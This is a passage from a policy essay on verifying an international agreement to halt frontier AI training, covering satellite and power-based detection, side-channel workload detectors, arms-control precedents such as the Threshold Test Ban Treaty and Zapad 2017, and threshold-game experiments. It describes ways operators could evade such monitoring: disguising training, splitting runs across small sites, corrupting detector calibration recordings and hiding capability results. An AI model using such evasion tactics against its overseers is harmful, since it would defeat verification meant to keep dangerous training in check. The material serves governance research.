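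Some chips could be in hidden data centres. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s because it draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. This estimate rests on one study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

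Whether this matters depends on the limit. The table uses section one's assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Chips at the hidden site | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner conceals it | 3 days | 289 days |
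| 100,000 | Yes, and concealment is difficult | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites would be a useful check on a limit of 10^26 operations, but a poor one on MIRI's limit of 10^24, because a site that satellites would probably miss could perform that many operations in a month. A lower limit protects better against dangerous models if everyone obeys it, but violations are much harder to detect.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Estimates put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of the rival's power companies. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods suggest, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000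 chips cannot be ruled out if a state works hard to hide them.

A violator could also split a training run across many sites. MIRI's draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a group of 16 would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Sixty-three such groups training one model together would need 29 days if they lost no speed. In practice they would lose some, because the chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but methods for distributing training are improving. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. They also warn that inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only a few hundred chips.

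### Checking what the chips do

Switching the chips off is the surest way to stop training, and inspectors can confirm it by checking the power supply. But that would also shut down the AI services people already use. The other methods are meant to let permitted work continue.

One way for states to check one another is to re-run declared work. The operator records everything needed to repeat each job, and a verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips did what the operator said. The difficulty is building a data centre that both the United States and China trust with their companies' code.

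Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need cameras and access to the network equipment, but would not need to see any code. The limits might also block legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training across slow connections could defeat them.

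In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart graded the feasibility of dozens of verification methods and estimated how long each would take to prepare.

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Detailed records of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
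| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Comparing chips' power use or network traffic with recordings of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that prove their location by answering signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure hardware that monitors or restricts a chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of the methods in the full report were not ready to use, and many needed years of research. However, giving inspectors more access can often replace the missing technology. An inspector who may read all the code on a cluster, for example, doesn't need a secure chip to report what the cluster is running. The quickest way to make secure hardware might be to put an existing AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervises it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version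 in less than two years.

Researchers have since tested the comparison with approved work. A chip's power draw changes with what it is doing, and an outsider can measure it with a sensor on the supply cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment with 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a similar approach using readings from the chip itself, which can be collected without overhead but are easier to fake.

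A classifier of this kind learns from examples of training, so it can miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that detection in one earlier test fell to 43% against an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson instead built a detector that learns only from permitted work and is meant to flag anything else. On one H200 running a small model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. When Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among ordinary use, it caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds.

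The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is very good for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and a verifier could ignore brief alarms, but the method needs testing on a large cluster.

An operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work that is used to set the detector's alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording, the detector missed all the training in one of the disguised runs and raised no extra alarms to warn the verifier. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, which requires some of the access that the sensor was meant to make unnecessary. Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to beat the detector, as a state probably would.

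Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would watch the cables that leave the data centre instead. Their device, which exists only as a design, would compute a short fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The verifier keeps the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier can pick fingerprints at random and demand that the operator submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks find at least one with a probability of:

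1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre. This method should make it very hard to get the finished model out through the cables, but it would not prevent a secret training run.

Even a small unverified share of computing can leave room for prohibited training runs. A million chips working for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations. If inspectors verified 99% of that, the rest would be enough for about 126 training runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, but only one at 10^26. A cheat would struggle to combine small amounts of time from a million chips into one run, especially if the connections between them were limited. Operation counts are also imprecise, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a run declared at 10^25. An agreement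 would have to specify which number counts.

### Using a model or improving it

Most of these checks try to separate training a model from running it, a distinction that is becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, the model is only being run while it attempts many problems, and training happens when its weights are adjusted afterwards. A model is also only being run when it writes training data for another model or researches how to build a better one. A company could run models for all of these purposes on monitored chips and adjust the weights at a small hidden site.

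MIRI's draft partly addresses this with a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations on further training of a finished model. Scher also suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, or having software scan what models write for signs of forbidden research. Scanning could catch a model designing its successor, but it would also expose customers' conversations. A government might refuse to let foreigners read those even if it had nothing to hide.

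### Research on eight chips

Some AI progress takes very little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The work becomes easier to detect later, when developers have to test their ideas on more chips because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

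Until then, inspectors have to rely on what people tell them. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that inspectors could interview the most important ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The right may deter cheating without being used, or governments may find it too hostile to use.

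Whistleblowers might help expose secret AI projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. If each member of a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project with 200 staff and 18% for one with 20. A government would presumably choose its most loyal people, so the real chances could be much lower.

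AI systems that do research by themselves would let secret projects run with even fewer people, and inspectors could not protect a model as they might protect a human witness, by taking the witness and their family abroad. However, monitoring everything a declared AI system does raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent for checking a numerical limit. The treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), limited underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It took effect only in December 1990, but both governments said they were observing it from 1976.

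The Americans estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. Earthquake stations around the world measured the waves from an explosion, and analysts converted the strength of the waves into kilotons using a formula based on earlier explosions of known size. Most of those had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produced stronger waves there and the formula overestimated its yield. The formula had already given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

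According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), American analysts corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) attributed these incorrect claims of cheating to the failure to account for geology. A study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did when measured by the same methods. It concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance.

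The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table shows how often a test would appear to break the limit at that accuracy and at the factor of 1.3 that officials claimed for on-site measurements. It assumes that errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

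| True yield | Appears above 150 kilotons (factor of 2) | Appears above 150 kilotons (factor of 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kilotons | 26% | 5% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% |
| 160 kilotons | 57% | 69% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | Nearly 100% |

Better instruments make it much easier to judge tests of 120 or 200 kilotons, but a legal test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit will look illegal half the time, however good the instruments are. If analysts estimate a yield of 160 kilotons, with an uncertainty of a factor of two, that estimate is only about 2% more likely to come from an illegal test of 170 kilotons than from a legal one of 145, so both governments could look at the same measurement and honestly disagree about whether the test was legal.

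Results from several tests are much more informative than a single result. A state that tested five times at 200 kilotons would have less than one chance in 2,000 of appearing to comply every time. But repetition does not remove a consistent error, such as the one caused by Nevada's rock. To remove that error, the two sides had to compare their methods on explosions of known size.

Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly either, so the treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. This allowance, known as the "whoops" clause, prevented a small accident from becoming a diplomatic crisis. An AI agreement could similarly allow for a training run that slightly exceeded a limit if the developer reported it promptly.

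The Reagan administration wanted more certainty and proposed measuring explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. The speed of the crushing indicated the yield. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each invited the other's scientists to a nuclear test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control. At the Nevada test, the on-site CORRTEX method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the treaty limit, while distant Soviet stations that American officials had called unreliable gave 140. American officials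 said the test was within the limit.

The two countries agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, along with a companion treaty on explosions for peaceful purposes. They also set up a joint commission to discuss questions about compliance, according to the State Department's page on the companion, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* (1976). Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials who wanted to continue testing exaggerated the uncertainty in measurements to delay a complete ban, and that measurement had never been the real obstacle.

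AI measurements are less precise than the seismic ones were. The top of METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times its best estimate, compared with twice for the seismic measurements. American and Chinese testers could reduce consistent errors by first testing the same open-weight model and comparing results, as the test-ban scientists did with explosions of known size.

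For AI, however, a pattern of results may emerge too late. The Nixon and Ford governments accepted the factor of two because a single Soviet test somewhat above the limit would have brought little military advantage, and repeated violations would have shown up. But one forbidden training run might produce a model that its owner could use for years. An AI agreement therefore needs a larger margin between the limit and the danger than the test ban did.

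### Inspectors see secrets too

On-site checks bring a rival's experts into sensitive places, as the 1988 experiment brought foreign scientists onto nuclear test sites. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that the information needed to show a state is complying may also help a rival to attack or overtake it. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also make the inspected state less safe, the two sides will keep arming even when both would prefer an agreement. Their examples include Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and the Cold War rivalry between the superpowers.

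The argument fits AI well. An adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of frontier AI code to that of nuclear weapons' locations. The problem is probably worst in the dormant phase, when companies are still competing and inspectors need access to their best models. Once training has stopped everywhere, knowing how to train a better model is less immediately useful, although it would become valuable again if the agreement collapsed.

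One reply is that inspectors need to know only whether a model has passed the test, not how its developer built it. A sealed chip could in principle report just "yes" or "no". Re-running declared work and fingerprinting network traffic are also meant to limit what inspectors see. Both sides then have to trust the equipment, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could rule out tampering by a highly capable state. Their own design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust by splitting the light in the optical cables, so that the operator can see exactly what the verifier receives.

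Governments can also choose checks that reveal less. Limits on connections require no access to code, and counting chips reveals less than reading the programs on them. If inspectors do have to read code, Scher and Thiergart suggest that they live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

These replies are fairly convincing for the active phase, when the parties mostly need to know what the chips are doing, but weaker for a disputed trigger. If a sealed test returns "yes" by a narrow margin, both the government that has to stop and its rival will want to see the answers, the scoring and the model's other results. Settling the dispute therefore requires revealing more secrets when the model is closer to the threshold.

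### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American companies have given outsiders unusually close access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

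During the dormant phase, inspectors would need access inside AI companies, where people can learn about models long before their release. The US regulator for nuclear power has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes doing the same for an international slowdown, with inspectors who work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that unapproved training runs would then be extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible at sites the inspectors can enter, but a run could still be hidden at a site they don't know about.

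A Chinese official has little reason to be reassured by the present arrangements. The companies chose the evaluators and granted access voluntarily, and none of the evaluators answers to Beijing. METR's October report contains redactions, but even a complete and honest account of Anthropic would not cover its American competitors or a secret government project. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator inside DeepSeek.

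Each government would learn more if it could choose some of the inspectors at the other's companies, but those inspectors would then work close to the secrets their own country most wants. A joint team might be an acceptable compromise. Its members could test models together on the company's premises, take no files home, and tell both governments at the same time whether a model had reached the threshold.

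## What would states do as the threshold comes near?

A joint team of testers could tell both governments at the same moment that a system had passed the test, but neither government is likely to be surprised. Each would have watched the results climb for months and had time to act. A state could hurry to improve its position before the restrictions lock it in, keep its reported figures just under the threshold, dispute the threshold and the evidence, or hide a result that would trigger the restrictions, which might be the only one of these actions the agreement forbids.

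### Hurrying before the limits arrive

A halt on training leaves each country roughly where it stands when the halt begins. The follower therefore wants to catch up before then, and the leader wants to get further ahead. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If that is right, a Chinese government that signed would probably use the dormant phase to close the gap.

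Economists have studied a similar rush in fossil fuels. An oil field holds a limited amount of oil, and its owner chooses when to sell it. If a law will restrict oil use in ten years, oil left in the ground until then will earn less, so the owner sells more now. The extra supply lowers today's price and people burn more, so a law meant to cut emissions raises them until it takes effect. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox".

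The first empirical test gave a mixed result. The US Acid Rain Program became law in November 1990, but its cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants began only in January 1995. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, examined coal deliveries in the years between. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts. Plants with more freedom in the coal market burned significantly more coal, but power plants as a whole did not, and there was no switch to coal with more sulphur. Most plants bought coal under contracts averaging about ten years, so they could not easily take advantage of lower prices. Plants that needed state regulators to approve their plans for meeting the cap tended to buy cleaner coal early.

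Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, found stronger support in the oil market. They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions but never became law. Betting markets in 2009 and 2010 gave a daily estimate of the bill's chances of passing. When its chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%, and that the debate alone raised total consumption by about one day's worth. Prices also fell after unexpected news from two court cases, one Dutch and one American, that pointed to tighter limits.

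The rush therefore seems to be real but modest, and contracts and regulators can limit it. It could be stronger for AI because a model trained early, unlike a barrel of oil sold early, remains available to the company throughout the active phase, unless the agreement also restricts existing models. But companies that are already building as fast as the supply of chips and electricity allows cannot speed up much. Expected restrictions might also discourage investment in data centres that may soon stand idle. Oil and gas companies seem to have reacted to climate policies partly by investing less.

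A capability threshold would also give states a reason to buy chips quickly and delay training better models, since only the training brings the restrictions closer. A careful government would build data centres and avoid training any model that could reach the threshold, so that it had a large reserve of computing power when the restrictions took effect.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why this reserve would worry a rival. It models a follower that is six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of American or Chinese abilities, but they suggest that building up computing power in the dormant phase could cut the other side's time to respond to a secret advance by more than half.

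States could agree to limit the build-up from the first day, but the leader and the follower would object to different limits. Suppose the leader has 10 million AI chips, the follower has 2 million, and each may add 50% a year. After two years they have 22.5 million and 4.5 million. The follower would object because the gap has grown from 8 million chips to 18 million, even though the ratio is unchanged. A common ceiling of 12 million would let the follower catch up, so the leader would object. It would have some reason to, because in Gan's model an agreement between more equal countries leaves less time to respond to cheating.

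Any such limit would restrict states before the trigger, making the agreement less conditional and less acceptable to a sceptical government like B, which was willing to sign largely because the dormant phase imposed few burdens. A moderate version might only require states to declare new data centres and justify unusually fast growth. Wagman already counts unusual growth in computing power as a warning sign, so a rush to build could bring the restrictions forward.

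### 12,700 troops

If an agreement's duties changed sharply at a compute threshold of 10^24 operations, companies would have reason to plan runs just below it, at 9.8 × 10^23 for example. This is acceptable if the figure is true and the threshold is set at the right level, because the company is doing what the agreement requires. It becomes a problem if the figure is false, or if the company has divided one large project into several small ones on paper.

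European governments have had this problem with military exercises. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states had to give notice of exercises with 25,000 or more personnel, according to the OSCE, a security organisation that includes nearly all European states, the United States and Canada. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, continued this work so that governments can tell an exercise from preparations for an attack. States must now give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and allow observers at 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

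In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad ("West"). According to NATO (2017), they announced 12,700 troops, 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. That was 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers.

Few people in the West believed it. Before the exercise, *Zapad-2017* (2017), from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that Moscow was almost certainly not telling the whole truth. NATO officials suspected that the organisers had split one exercise into parts to stay under 13,000 troops, according to a Baltic Times report quoted in romeosquared.eu's *Russia denies access for observers to Zapad 2017* (2017). Afterwards NATO put the number at nearly 100,000, spread from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine. *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reported that Russia's ambassador to the alliance disputed what NATO had counted.

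Independent analysts doubted both figures. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) concluded that the real number was almost certainly lower than in early Western reports. ZOiS (2017), a research centre in Berlin, thought the number almost certainly exceeded 12,700. It also thought that expectations of 100,000 had overlooked the difference between active forces and accompanying ones, such as the National Guard and support units. No outsider has established the true number, though observers could have settled this kind of dispute.

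A long series of figures just under a limit is good evidence of gaming, though a single one could be a coincidence. NATO officials told DW that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. It declared about 12,000 for Zapad in 2013, but later estimates were 75,000 or more. According to War on the Rocks, Russian officials have sometimes said after an exercise that it was far larger than declared. Inspectors under an AI agreement could watch for the same pattern, and would have good reason to examine a company's records more closely if it reported ten runs in a row between 9 × 10^23 and 10^24 operations.

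In 2012 a resolution before the OSCE's parliamentary assembly called for lower thresholds. That would bring more exercises under the rules, but a state that can report 40,000 troops as four separate exercises can also report them as eight. Using several indicators is more promising, because it is harder to keep all of them low at once. The 1986 Stockholm agreement, on which the Vienna Document built, set a threshold of 300 tanks as well as one for troops. The announcement for Zapad 2017 listed 250 tanks, which is below that line, but a second indicator adds little if the same government supplies both figures.

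The other remedy is to set the threshold well below the level at which models become dangerous. Every company could then have a model just under the threshold without much harm. Section five used breakout time to work out how large this margin should be. However, a margin does not help against a false report.

### Keeping a result quiet

A developer has the same reason to hide that its model passed a capability test as to hide an accident, and it may not have to lie to do so. It could give testers too little time to find out all the model can do, or skip the one test the model is likely to pass.

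Rewards for early disclosure could change this calculation. Suppose six months of silence are worth 6 units to a company, and exposure leaves it with a loss of 10. If the chance of exposure is 30%, silence is worth:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2

A reward worth more than 1.2 would make disclosure better than silence. If the chance of exposure is only 10%, silence is worth 4.4, so weaker inspections require a much larger reward. Competition authorities use a similar method when they spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment.

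The reward might be permission to keep selling the disclosed model, extra time to close down current projects, or money for safety research. A large reward for reporting the first pass would encourage companies to race for it, so the reward should roughly make up for what the company loses by reporting early, without adding to its technical lead.

Another approach is to make research less secret. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal, is an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier development. In Gan's description of the scenario, they agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. The plan makes AI research transparent during the pause. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the idea because researchers could find out which developments are alarming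 and stop pursuing them.

Starting openness in the dormant phase would make a dangerous result much harder to hide, but it would also speed up the follower. In Gan's model, about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from methods that spread from the leader, and openness would presumably make them spread faster. The leader would give up some of its lead in return for warning. Sharing test results but not training methods might preserve most of the warning while giving up less of the lead.

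### An experiment with poker chips

These responses are tempting partly because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment to test how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the participants.

In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to play with, and another €20 that could not be spent but ensured that nobody would go home with a loss. The rules were as follows:

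1. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
2. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had contributed it.
3. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.
4. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

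Ten groups played with these rules. In other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200 chips, or both were random. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), later published in *Nature Climate Change*, added three narrower ranges, with 100 students for each. The table combines the results.

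| Threshold in chips | Loss | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

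The other six groups in the 145–155 version had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140–160 or 135–165, no group had any chance. In the two versions with the widest range, four of the 20 groups contributed enough to have a chance, at most 20%, but all four lost when the wheel was spun. In each of the two known-threshold groups that failed, one player had given far less than promised.

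Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but a little uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. Players facing the widest range of possible thresholds proposed higher totals than those who knew the threshold, 166 chips on average against 152, but then contributed about half as much.

### Why a known line holds

Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, or 135 in all. If the tenth also gives 15, they cost €6, the pool pays the player €7.50, and nobody suffers the loss. The player ends with:

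11 − 6 + 7.50 = €12.50

If the tenth player gives nothing, the pool pays €6.75 but everyone loses €15, leaving that player with €2.75. Cheating makes that player €9.75 worse off, so no outside authority has to punish anyone. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that nature herself enforces such an agreement. The players still need to trust one another to some extent, because one player's chips are wasted if nobody else contributes. Pledges helped them coordinate.

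When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip only improves the chances of a good outcome and no longer decides it. The table shows what an extra €1 chip is worth once the pool is within the range.

| Width of the range | Improvement in the chance of avoiding the loss | Value to the player who pays | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chips (145–155) | 10 points | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 20 chips (140–160) | 5 points | €0.80 | €8.00 |
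| 100 chips (100–200) | 1 point | €0.20 | €2.00 |

The group gains from the extra chip in every case. But when the range is 20 chips wide, the player who buys the chip pays €1 for a benefit to them of only €0.80, so each player prefers to let the others pay. The break-even width is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips, and cooperation collapsed just where this calculation predicts. The same incentive makes a safety margin hard to keep. With a range of 100–200, the group's best choice is to give 200 chips and be safe wherever the threshold is, but no player has a reason to pay a full share of that margin.

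For AI, the relevant uncertainty exceeds the break-even width if it is even roughly as wide as METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6. But the break-even width depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, contributing would have been worthwhile even with the widest range. Governments that feared extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty, while governments that expected a moderate loss would not.

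According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Better tests could narrow the range in which an AI threshold might lie, but a modest improvement may change nothing. Players did as badly with a range of 140–160 as with 135–165. Barrett and Dannenberg also caution that early warnings of a climate tipping point can be false, or come when little can still be done.

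### Where the game differs from AI

The players had nothing to gain by crossing the threshold first, because everyone lost the same amount if the group failed. But a country that built a dangerous AI system first might gain a lasting advantage, at least if it could control the system. Even when the players knew the threshold, a private prize of more than €9.75 for the player who held back would have made cheating worthwhile. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a shared danger, such as loss of control, than to a contest for power.

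An agreement's trigger also differs from the threshold in the game because reaching it brings restrictions, while the catastrophe lies at some unknown point beyond it. Drafters can define the trigger precisely without knowing where the danger begins. A precise trigger would deter states the way the 150-chip threshold deterred players only if the states believed that going past it would hurt them.

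The students also all knew the range and the odds, so they agreed on the average loss. States A and B disagree widely about the chance of danger, so the finding that an uncertain loss did no harm may not apply to them. A computer counted the students' chips, so nobody could lie about a contribution. The stakes were small and each group played for real only once, whereas governments deal with one another for decades and can punish cheating in other ways.

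### Disputing the line

In the experiment, a wheel determined the threshold, so nobody could dispute it. Governments can dispute a test, and a government that wants to continue training may only need to create enough doubt about the threshold, without showing that its models are safe. When the range of possible thresholds in the experiment widened from 10 chips to 20, the number of groups sure to avoid the loss fell from four to none. A government might have a similar effect if it persuades others that the range is twice as wide as they thought.

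A state could dispute the count, as Russia did when it objected to which forces NATO had included in the Zapad military exercise. It could also accept the count but argue that the threshold is in the wrong place, or it could question the other side's motives. In September 2026, Chinese experts quoted in the Chinese newspaper Global Times said that both sides of the American debate about slowing AI wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Better test results would not persuade a government that believed this.

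Two governments can read the same borderline measurement honestly and still disagree, as section seven showed. This makes tactical disputes hard to expose, since they look the same from outside as honest ones.

Using several indicators also helps, because a state would have to cast doubt on more than one kind of evidence. Before anyone has a model near the threshold, the parties could publish which results would convince them. If a government said in 2027 that completing eight of ten research projects would be enough, it would find it awkward to dispute the result when a model completed nine in 2028. It would also be harder to call the test an American weapon if Chinese experts had helped write it.

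### Do restrictions in steps help?

States gain more from all four responses when a great deal depends on a single finding. Many proposals therefore tighten the restrictions in steps. For example, a time horizon of 40 hours could trigger monthly tests, 80 hours could trigger a limit on new data centres, and 160 hours could trigger a halt to frontier training.

Suppose a state would lose 10 units from the halt, as in section three, and 2 units in trust and trade from obstructing a finding. It will obstruct a finding that brings the whole halt at once. If the halt comes in ten steps and the state loses 1 unit from each, obstruction is never worthwhile. If it comes in three steps with losses of 1, 3 and 6, the state will accept the first and obstruct the other two. By this reasoning, steps work if the state loses less from each one than from obstructing it. Steps also let governments practise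 on small decisions. Scher and colleagues favour a staged approach partly because arms control has historically developed in stages.

The argument against ten steps is that they create ten thresholds, and states can try to stay under each one and dispute the evidence that it has been crossed. If honest disagreements delayed each step by only two months, the last would come 20 months late. At the doubling time METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can do would grow about 47-fold in those 20 months, although the early steps should slow the growth. A state that expects each small concession to lead to the next may also resist the first as if the whole halt depended on it.

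The Vienna Document supports the pessimists. It already has two steps, requiring notice of exercises at 9,000 troops and observers at 13,000, and the total announced for Zapad 2017 was just under 13,000. In February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus how many troops were taking part in another joint exercise with Russia. The Russian ambassador to Belarus said that the forces were below even the limit for notice, according to *Vienna Document*, an encyclopaedia article. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. Even with two steps, a government with so much to hide had too much to lose by reporting honestly, and perhaps smaller steps would not have changed that.

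Drafters could also replace the steps with a slope. Suppose that h is the longest time horizon of any model, in hours, and that between 60 and 160 hours each country may increase its computing power every year by:

(160 − h) ÷ 2 per cent

A sliding limit allows growth of 50% a year at a horizon of 60 hours, 25% at 110 hours and none at 160. Understating a model's horizon by ten hours lets a country grow only five percentage points faster. With a single threshold at 160 hours, reporting 155 instead of 165 would avoid the restrictions altogether. A sliding limit therefore gives states no single threshold to stay just below and makes each dispute smaller, but governments would need an accepted measurement all the time instead of once.

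Steps or a slope would probably help most with last-minute rushes and disputes, because any one finding would have smaller consequences. They would help much less with hidden results. A company that conceals its best model altogether can understate the horizon by 100 hours as easily as by ten, and on this slope a 100-hour understatement would be enough to allow 50% growth where the agreement should have required a complete stop.

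## What would keep a state in the agreement once restrictions begin?

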